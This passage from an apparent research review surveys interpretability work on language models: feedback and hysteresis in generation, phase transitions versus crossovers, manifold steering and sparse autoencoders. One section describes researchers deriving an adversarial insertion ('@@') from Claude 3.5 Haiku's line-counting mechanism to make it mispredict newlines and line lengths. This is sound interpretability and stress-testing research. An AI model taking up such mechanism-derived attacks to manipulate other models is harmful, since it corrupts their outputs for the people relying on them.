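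A standard transformer applies each layer once, with different weights, so it doesn't repeat one update until the state settles. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether a choice still locks in during a single pass. The experimenters added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the network had converted the steering vector into a lasting internal change by then, the effect on behaviour should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, across one Qwen and one Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 18 to 25.

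### Feedback through generated text

Generation does repeat one operation many times, because every token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Suppose a model keeps choosing between behaviours A and B, and let $m$ be the average of its recent choices, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Suppose also that the log-odds of choosing A next are $2(Jm + h)$, where $J$ is the influence of the model's own earlier choices and $h$ is the push from the rest of the prompt. The expected next choice is then $\tanh(Jm + h)$, and a steady state has to reproduce itself:

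$$m = \tanh(Jm + h).$$

Physicists use this equation as a simple model of a magnet. With $h = 0$, the outcome depends on whether $J$ is above 1. For $J = 0.5$, an initial lean of 0.8 fades to 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09, and the only stable state is an even mixture. For $J = 2$, an initial lean of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and settles at 0.96. A lean the other way settles at −0.96, so there are two stable states.

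An outside push that slowly rises and then falls produces hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction from which the push arrived. For $J = 2$ the equation gives:

| Push $h$ | $m$ while the push rises | $m$ while the push falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| −0.4 | −0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | −0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two states coexist as long as the push is smaller than

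$$h_c = \sqrt{J(J-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - 1/J},$$

which is 0.53 for $J = 2$. At that point the old state vanishes and $m$ jumps. Steepness alone doesn't reveal hysteresis, though. For $J = 0.9$ there is only one state at every $h$, yet near $h = 0$ it moves ten times as fast as it would without feedback.

Generated text can also cause a switch without any change in external input. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) modelled a single attention head whose summary of the context shifts with each new token. The output changes when the summary's dot product with one option exceeds its dot product with another, which can happen far into a response. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 still switches to repeating phrases when only its attention layers remain.

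When a model samples its tokens at random, such states are long-lived but not permanent. Farid found that the chance of leaving a repetition loop in GPT-2 and Pythia falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the logit gap between the repeated token and the most likely alternative. For a gap of 5, leaving the loop would take around 150 tokens at $T = 1$ and 22,000 at $T = 0.5$. The gap widens as the loop repeats, then levels off.

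### Tests for hysteresis in language models

The equation for $m$ is a model and needs testing. A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing between calls except its context, and identical contexts give identical probabilities. Hysteresis can therefore exist only relative to a summary of the context, such as the current outside push, that leaves out the model's earlier outputs.

In the most direct test, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents without memory, all running the same language model. At each step, one agent saw a shuffled list of the others' opinions and chose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, nearly all the measured choice probabilities fitted the tanh curve. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, over 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the region where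 the equation allows two stable states.

They then added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and varied the number and side of these agents in small steps, first in one direction and then in reverse. For one pair of positions on gender, the group switched at different points in the two directions. In a separate run on the same pair, 35 stubborn agents made the group switch, and it kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, as the equation predicted.

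Part of the gap between the two sweeps could be lag. De Marzo and colleagues allowed 50 steps at each setting, and if a step there means one agent's update, each agent updated only about once. As *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) points out, a system swept at finite speed need not switch where the stable state disappears. Slower sweeps would test this, because a gap due only to lag should shrink towards zero. Lag is a less likely explanation for the groups that kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents had gone.

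For most models, $J$ also falls as the group grows, according to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall to the model having more trouble detecting a narrow majority as the list grew, though it still recognised a clear majority in a list of any length.

Jones found two stable states in a single model, though not in ordinary text generation. He used a loop that feeds back the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of one chosen token, and the prompt never grows. At one setting of temperature and steering, Qwen2.5-0.5B repeats "is it" from one starting point and "The existence" from another. Both families of loops were present at 9,675 of 49,152 settings. Jones examined eight places where the text from a fixed start changed family. At two of them, both loops were stable on both sides of the change.

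This system also provides a rare example of a successful forecast. When a stable loop vanishes, the text stays near it for a while before moving on. For the "is it" loop, the standard formula gives a delay of about $\pi/\sqrt{123\,\varepsilon}$ repetitions, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the steering strength is past the point where the loop vanishes. The delay is 28 repetitions for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 283 for $\varepsilon = 0.000001$. Jones computed such delays from the network's derivatives before running the tests, and 42 of 48 were correct to within one iteration.

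Evidence from conversations shows that behaviours persist, but not that there are two stable states. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether behaviours such as refusal occurred in successive turns. It added the probability of staying in the behaviour to the probability of staying out of it. The sum is 1 if history has no effect, and it averaged 1.31, with values near 1.6 for refusal. In the paper's two-state model, the excess over 1 is the fraction of a difference in the behaviour's probability that remains after one turn. For refusal, about 7 per cent would remain after five turns, so the effect of earlier behaviour fades rather than becoming permanent. Consecutive questions were also chosen to be similar, which could by itself make consecutive answers similar.

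Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models taking a wrong turn early in a conversation tend not to recover. Two stable states would produce this pattern, but so could a slowly fading influence. No published experiment appears to have strengthened and then weakened an outside influence within one ordinary conversation while leaving the model's own replies in place. Such a test would need to control for the order of the evidence. Matching the current answer would not be enough, because *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that contexts producing the same prediction can lead to very different predictions after new evidence.

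### First-order transitions, continuous transitions and crossovers

Physicists classify abrupt changes by how the order parameter, here $m$, responds as a control parameter such as $J$ or $h$ varies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) restates the textbook definitions. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and two phases can coexist. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, while fluctuations become very large. A crossover is a change from one regime to another with no singular point, however steep the curve.

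The equation for $m$ can produce all of these. Changing $h$ from negative to positive at $J = 2$ gives a first-order transition. Raising $J$ through 1 at $h = 0$ gives a continuous transition. The stable value of $m$ is 0 up to $J = 1$, then rises to 0.17 at $J = 1.01$ and 0.50 at $J = 1.1$. Changing $h$ at $J = 0.9$ gives a crossover.

True singularities require an infinite system. In a finite group of $N$ interacting units, random fluctuations eventually move the group from one state to the other, and the long-run average of $m$ is a smooth function of $h$ that becomes steeper around the crossover as $N$ grows. At $J = 2$, the log-odds of finding the group in the upper state are about $1.9Nh$ when $h$ is small. Raising the probability of the upper state from 10 to 90 per cent therefore requires an increase in $h$ of about 0.23 for 10 units and 0.0023 for 1,000.

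It is less clear what $N$ should be for a neural network. Farid notes that one pass runs through a fixed, small number of layers, so there is no long-time limit in which a transition could become sharp. The boundaries that Janiak and colleagues measured get steeper in larger models, but that alone doesn't show that they approach a true transition. Claiming one would require measuring how the width shrinks across a range of model sizes or context lengths.

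Studies of sampling temperature show how easily a crossover can be mistaken for a phase transition. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) describes a critical temperature below which text is repetitive and above which it is incomprehensible. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports two changes, near $T = 0.02$ and $T = 0.5$. The change near 0.5 also appeared in a trivial model that samples words by their overall frequency. Words in that model don't interact, so the paper suggests calling this change a crossover.

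### Jumps produced by the metric

Some reported jumps come from the way researchers score the output. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued this about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, the chance that the whole answer is correct is $q^{10}$. This chance rises from 0.1 per cent at $q = 0.5$ to only 11 per cent at $q = 0.8$, then to 90 per cent at $q = 0.99$. A small test set exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 0.1 per cent will usually score zero.

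Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer and colleagues found larger models got a larger share of the digits right on addition problems, so their ability improved gradually under a metric that gives partial credit.

Several replies report abrupt changes under continuous metrics too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions throughout training. Accuracy began to improve once the training loss fell below a threshold, and so did two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token.

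These results rule out the coarsest artefact. But because probability is a sigmoid function of the log-odds, a steady drift in the log-odds would still make both the probability and the Brier score stay flat and then rise. Loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is a better measure because it falls steadily even while the probability is close to zero.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer sums than any in training. Instead of scoring exact matches, they measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously if each token's loss does. At many model sizes, the runs still split into a group that had learned to handle longer sums and a group that had not. The result also held for a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B,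 after they reset its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture containing 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. They used a dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, and rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$).

Zhao and colleagues also explain how gradual and abrupt changes can coexist. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random starting points.

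Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Most of this debate concerns model size and training, but the same checks apply when the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. An experimenter can take small steps and test whether a straight line fits the log-odds as well as a curve with a jump. They can also look at individual prompts before averaging them, because averages can hide real switches. If 100 prompts each switch abruptly, but after different numbers of examples, their average will rise smoothly.

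## Finding manifolds in language models and steering along them

Gurnee and colleagues traced one sharp switch, the switch to predicting a newline, almost all the way through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text should predict a newline exactly when the next word would not fit. One extra character can change the right answer. The researchers then used what they had learned to make the model get this prediction wrong.

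### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

The main example is a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The word "aluminum" needs ten more characters, counting the space before it and the full stop, so a newline should come next. If the line were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. The model receives only tokens, which carry no character counts, and nothing in the input marks the margin. It has to estimate the length of the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

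For larger tests, the team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

A linear regression on early activations recovers the character count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$, where 1 is perfect), even though the counts lie on the rippled, six-dimensional curve discussed earlier. This is possible because a curve can still rise steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does in height.

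Attention heads, mainly five in the first layer, build this curve from the token lengths contained in the embeddings. At the start of a line, each of these five heads attends only to the preceding newline. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it spreads its attention over the recent tokens instead. The attention pattern therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, which gives a rough character count at about four characters per token. The head then adjusts this estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, but the heads change at different points in the text, so their sum curves. Together, the five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

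Other heads use the rotation described earlier to compare this count with the line width, which the model stores at the newline tokens. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between count and width vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1, and matches each count to a slightly larger width. As the line nears its limit, such a head attends strongly to the earlier newline, whatever the width. A single head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets distinguishes these cases.

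Late in the network, the number of characters remaining, $r$, and the length of the likely next word, $w$, vary in almost perpendicular directions. Each combination of the two therefore has its own position, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit ($w \le r$) from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using averaged activations. On real text, it separated the two cases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The representations up to this point vary gradually, but the preferred token changes as soon as the word is one character too long. An observer who could read $r$ and $w$ from the activations would know how close the model was to switching.

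Two interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The team also replaced the part of the activation that encoded a count of 42 characters with the average for another count. They did this for the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and the probability of a newline changed accordingly.

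### An illusion predicted from the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a weakness by checking what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. The string is a delimiter in these files, so it can make sense to start counting there. The team then inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, where it means nothing, while keeping the line the same length. The heads still attended to it, which disrupted the newline prediction.

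The same trick worked when the model was asked which of two lines was shorter, regardless of the order of the options. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one. It apparently measured length from the "@@", as it would in a git diff.

Almost any odd insertion might confuse a model, so they also tried 180 different two-character sequences in the same places. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most sequences lowered it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few lowered it a lot, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. The sequences that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability more.

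This is one of the few cases in which researchers found a prompt that changes a model's behaviour by reasoning from its internal workings. They predicted from the mechanism that "@@" would be disruptive, but not how far the probability would fall, and they found the other disruptive sequences only by testing. All 180 tests used the same text. The researchers identified "@@" because they knew which heads write to the count curve and what else those heads attend to; the curve's shape alone would not have been enough.

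Such a clean mechanism may be unusual. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, testing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. One-dimensional curves appeared when the model could compute the value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or interpret meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception to this pattern, since it also depends on many positions. Gurnee and colleagues suspect their results were so clean because line breaking is common in training text and the model does it well.

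### Curves for the mean and spread of a distribution

Line breaking has one right answer at each position, but in *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues used a task with a correct output distribution. They drew whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and gave them to Llama-3.2-1B as text, such as "533,460,689,432". This model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a curve over those numbers that can be compared directly with the source distribution. The two match well after about 100 numbers. That is too few for the bell shape to be visible in the data, so the model seems to start with a bias towards bell curves.

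Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In each case the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved path, and the two paths were roughly at right angles. The activations for all combinations of mean and standard deviation form a surface. Adding the displacements along the two paths did not accurately predict the activation for a new combination. Many theories of manifolds assume that displacements add in this way, and that assumption fails here, at least for two properties as closely related as these.

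A probe choosing among nine means was correct 87 per cent of the time in the earliest layer and 99 per cent in layer 15. Probes trained to tell two neighbouring means apart worked only locally. One trained on 300 and 350 did worse on 350 and 400, and its accuracy fell towards chance for pairs further along. Sarfati and colleagues attribute this to the path's curvature, which changes the direction that separates neighbouring means. But a probe that keeps its original cut-off would fail on distant pairs even if the path were straight, because 600 and 650, for example, are both far above a cut-off between 300 and 350. The plotted shape of the activations and the steering results described below are better evidence of curvature.

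### What happens when the source changes

To see how the model revises its estimate, Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The standard deviation was 100 throughout. The mean of the model's output moved quickly to the new value. The output's standard deviation rose sharply at first and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

The model therefore left the curve of means, passed through a state of high uncertainty, and rejoined the curve at the other end. If it had stayed on the curve, it would have passed through 400, 500 and 600 with the spread unchanged.

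They compared this with a statistician who assumes that all the numbers come from a single normal distribution. After $n$ numbers from the new source, the statistician's estimate of the mean is about

$$\frac{300 \times 1000 + 700\,n}{1000 + n}.$$

For $n = 300$, that is only 392, with a standard deviation of 196. The model adapts much faster than this statistician, but the comparison favours the model because the statistician rules out the change that occurred. A fairer standard would be a statistician who thought the source might change, and who would therefore also discount the old numbers.

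When the source alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, the model responded faster to later changes, and its activations took a more direct route. So the amount of evidence the model needs to switch depends on what it has seen before, even when the two sources stay the same.

*The Shape of Beliefs* calls the two end states attractors. The activations do settle near them, but the numbers always came from outside the model, so its own output could not hold it in either state, unlike in the feedback loops discussed earlier. The wide spread is also of limited use as a warning sign, because it appears only after the source has changed, and anyone with access to the output probabilities can see it without examining the activations.

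### Steering in a straight line and along the curve

Suppose that $h_0$ is the average activation for one value of a feature and $h_1$ the average for another. Linear steering moves the activation along the straight line

$$\pi(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For manifold steering, the experimenter first fits a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the averages for all the values, where $u$ is the position along the curve. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two endpoints, the path is

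$$\pi(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Both paths start and end at the same points, so any difference in behaviour arises in between. If a feature lies along a straight line, the two paths coincide, and the log-odds of the behaviour tend to change steadily with the amount of steering.

Sarfati and colleagues compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curved path in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. They moved activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the output had a mean of 500, but its spread was much larger than the intended 100. On the curved path, the spread stayed close to 100.

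Linear steering need not have this side effect. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas centred on 300 and 700 is an equally wide parabola centred on 500. If the model's logits were exactly parabolic, averaging the two sets would leave the spread at 100. The real logits must deviate from this shape, probably far from the mean, where all the probabilities are tiny and an error adds little to the training loss.

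The wide spread may be natural, since the model also became highly uncertain when its source changed. *The Shape of Beliefs* does not compare that uncertain state with the midpoint of the straight line. The results do show that linear steering changes two properties when the experimenter meant to change only one.

Wurgaft and colleagues made a broader comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using the weekday task and questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each task they fitted one curve to the activations and another to the model's output distributions. The output distributions have their own shape because the model gives more probability to wrong answers that are close to the right one. If the right answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the output distributions for the seven days also form a loop.

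They then asked whether distances along one curve match distances along the other, whether steering keeps the outputs close to those the model produces naturally, and whether the link also works in reverse. For the reverse test, they started with a path through natural outputs and searched computationally for activations that would produce it.

| Measurement | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
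|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit to the activation curve ($R^2$), path found in reverse | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
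| Fit to the activation curve ($R^2$), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, curved steering stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than straight steering did. Near the middle of a straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any answer of the right kind. In an example from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a model steered between two weekdays predicts tokens that aren't weekdays.

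The method also worked for surfaces and images. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model long random walks over it. They could move the model's prediction along a row of the grid by steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas linear steering produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

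These results are a reason for caution when using linear steering to predict switches, because an abrupt change can come from the path the experimenter chose. The same model may change gradually between the same endpoints along another path.

### What steering establishes about cause

These interventions show that later layers use the information in the edited activations, but not that the model normally computes by moving along the curve. Llama answers each weekday question in a separate pass, and its activations never have to move along the curve from Monday to Thursday.

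Part of the advantage of curved steering also comes from how the comparison was set up. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model naturally predicts those days. Any path through the same points should do well there, even one made of short straight segments. Testing such a path would show how much the curvature between the points contributes. The reverse test has a similar weakness, because the search covered only 32 of the directions already used to fit the activation curve. Activations outside those 32 directions might have produced the same outputs.

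The choice of layer also matters, as the dispute over weekdays showed. Wurgaft and colleagues edited a late layer, where the activation is close to being an answer, so a match between its shape and the shape of the outputs is less surprising than it would be in an early layer. Gurnee and colleagues edited a character count in early layers. The count never appears in the output, and the model has to combine it with a line width and a word length before it has any effect. Their edit therefore tested an intermediate step of the computation. Wurgaft and colleagues list testing such steps with their own method as future work.

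### Sparse autoencoders cut manifolds into tiles

All these experiments began with a concept that the researchers already had in mind. The most widely used tool for finding features without naming them first is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. For an activation $x$, it computes strengths $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$ and a reconstruction $zD$, where each row of $D$ is one dictionary direction. Training minimises

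$$\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z),$$

where the second term penalises using many directions at once. With an activation of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might have 32,768 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label.

This design follows the linear representation hypothesis, so it is not obvious how it represents a curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes, which the circle of weekdays can illustrate. In capture, a few entries act as coordinates and are active for every day. In shattering, each day has its own entry, so the circle is split into separate pieces. Dilution is in between, with many overlapping entries that each cover part of the circle.

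Five types of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold well took many more dictionary entries than the manifold has dimensions. Each entry covered one region of the manifold, and its response rose and fell smoothly across that region. On the curve for years, some entries covered a decade, while others responded to the year's final digit, so they became active once every ten years. In Goodfire's temperature example, an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end of the curve, and one about extreme heat responds at the other.

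Gurnee and colleagues found orderly tiling with a related kind of dictionary. Ten entries covered the character counts, usually with two active at a time, and dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. The researchers still consider a description in separate entries needlessly complicated when a single curve would do.

When entries tile a curve, gradual movement along it can look like a series of switches. As an activation moves smoothly along the curve, one entry fades out and the next fades in. A monitor that records only which entries are active would show sudden changes, even though the model's state changed steadily. Tiling also limits steering with a single entry, because pushing an activation far along that entry's direction takes it off the curve.

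The tiles may also explain some puzzling results about steering vectors. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no more often than chance. These vectors may change behaviour without using the model's own representation of the concept. Or the concept may be spread over many tiles, in which case no single entry represents it and the test could fail even if the vectors do use the model's representation.

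Bhalla and colleagues tried to identify which entries belong to the same manifold by looking at which tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active overall. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries by direction, which can miss connections because entries that belong to one manifold needn't point in similar directions. The new method recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe it as unreliable, because many entries respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

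### Manifold quality and reasoning

If models reason with these shapes, a model with a cleaner shape might reason better. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short questions about time. A typical prompt gives three people's birthdays and asks who is the oldest.

Their method starts from a guess about the shape, such as a circle, a line or a set of clusters. The guess fixes an ideal distance $d_{ij}$ between any two examples. For a circle of dates, this is the straight-line distance between two points on its edge. A computer then looks for a linear projection $W$ of the activations that reproduces these distances, and scores the result on examples it has not used:

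$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

A score of zero is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared the scores of seven candidate shapes instead of judging the shape from a picture. Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, though the durations in the prompts were also spaced logarithmically. The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt contained the same birthdays but asked who was born in summer, the representations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle.

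To test whether the model uses the shape, they added random noise to the activations of the date in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in the two dimensions of the fitted shape lowered accuracy, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, out of 3,072, had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in those two dimensions, but not that it needs the circular arrangement. Two random directions are also a weak control, because they are likely to miss everything the model uses. A stronger control would be two directions in which the activations vary a lot for some other reason.

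Across tasks and models, better fit correlated with higher accuracy, at 0.56. The relationship held only among the models that did better than chance, which were three sizes of Llama. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between tasks. Questions about seasons or parts of the day need only a few clusters, which fit almost perfectly, and the Llama models also answered these questions more accurately than most other questions.

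Within a single task, a cleaner manifold doesn't always go with higher accuracy. On birthdays, Qwen2.5-3B had the cleanest circle of the five instruction-tuned models, with $S$ around 0.04, yet it answered only 36 per cent of questions correctly, when guessing among three names would give 33. Llama-3.2-3B had a less clean circle, with $S$ around 0.08, but answered 81 per cent correctly. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how well a model uses its manifolds. A developer therefore can't infer from a clean shape that a model will behave reliably.

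### Limits of the evidence

Most of this work was done on small models. The steering experiments on language models used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Tiblias and colleagues found the same shapes in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but ran their noise test only on one with 3 billion.

The features are also unusually convenient because weekdays, ages, counts and means have values in a known order, which researchers need to draw the curve. Even when they know the order, researchers can look for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes, partly because they had not separated the length of the current line from the maximum width. They could fit the curves only after using a sparse dictionary to find the right quantities.

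*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* describes a method that doesn't need ordered values. It compares correct and incorrect solutions to find a low-dimensional subspace where errors show up in selected attention heads. While the model generates its output, the method measures how far each of these heads has deviated and corrects any that pass a threshold. This improved results in mathematics, programming and molecule generation, which suggests that some errors can be detected before they spread. But the method needs examples of the errors in advance, and a flat subspace reveals little about the shape of a concept.

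In their comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues steer only single predictions in which the answer directly names the feature's value. They leave longer responses and more abstract behaviour, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), to future work. It is harder to draw a curve for these. Tuesday and Wednesday lie between Monday and Thursday, but it isn't clear whether a model has any states between refusing a request and complying with it, or what those states would be.

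## Moving activations until the output changes

Steering along a curve requires a concept whose values have a known order. Researchers can look for abrupt switches without such a concept by taking any two prompts and moving in small steps from the activations of one to those of the other. In most models tested this way, the output barely changes at first, then changes quickly, then barely changes again.

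### Interpolating between two prompts

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported an early version of this pattern, and Janiak and colleagues followed with the first systematic account. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these two activations $A$ and $B$. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved:

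$$d(\alpha) = \big\| F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big) \big\| .$$

Here $F$ stands for all the remaining layers, and $\alpha$ takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Dividing by $d(1)$ gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output changes steadily, the slope is 1 everywhere. A slope of 10 means the output is changing ten times as fast as average.

In one example, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The small model Qwen2-0.5B continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The curve between them was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in the middle, so each activation seems to lie in its own stable region. But the curve between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was almost straight.

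The distance measure can itself produce a step. Heimersheim and Mendel mainly used the KL divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that this measure shows a step even when the experimenter moves the activation just before the final matrix, where no layers remain to create one. Janiak and colleagues avoided this by measuring distance before that matrix. They also saw the step in the logit difference between the top two predictions, so a steady drift in the log-odds can't explain it.

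They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was almost straight in untrained models and steepened during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. A steeper median could mean that more pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary or that each boundary is sharper. Maps of two-dimensional slices through activation space suggest both, since the boundaries sharpened during training and some regions appeared to split.

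Hundreds or thousands of units change sign along a path with only one visible boundary, so stable regions are much larger than a network's linear pieces. The count covers only the 4,864 units of this kind in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B and is based on only the two ends of the path, so the true number of crossings is higher.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their larger sample supports a simpler explanation, that the regions follow the last token. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, such as "the", even though the passages had nothing else in common. Pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still represents mostly the last token. The straight curve between "mist" and "dust" shows that token identity doesn't explain everything,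 but this evidence comes from a few hand-picked examples.

### Why real activations resist small changes

The usual explanation is error correction. Later layers need to suppress the interference that superposition causes. Small random changes to an activation look like interference, so the model should suppress them too.

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2 small's activations in random directions. When they started from a real activation, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The probabilities changed immediately when they started from a random point with the same average and covariance as real activations.

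Giglemiani and colleagues then tried to build artificial activations that behave like real ones. They combined entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, matching how often the entries are active and the angles between them. When they moved a real activation towards one of these, the output changed most steeply after a distance of about 22, compared with 21 towards another real activation and 26 towards a random point. A typical activation has length 56. But when they started from an artificial activation, the output stayed nearly constant over no greater a distance than when they started from a random point. Real activations therefore have some structure that a list of active dictionary entries and their angles doesn't capture.

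The plateaus appear to come mainly from the feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) found that the plateaus remained when they held the output of every attention block fixed along the path, but disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs fixed. A version of the model without the usual rescaling step had nearly the same plateaus.

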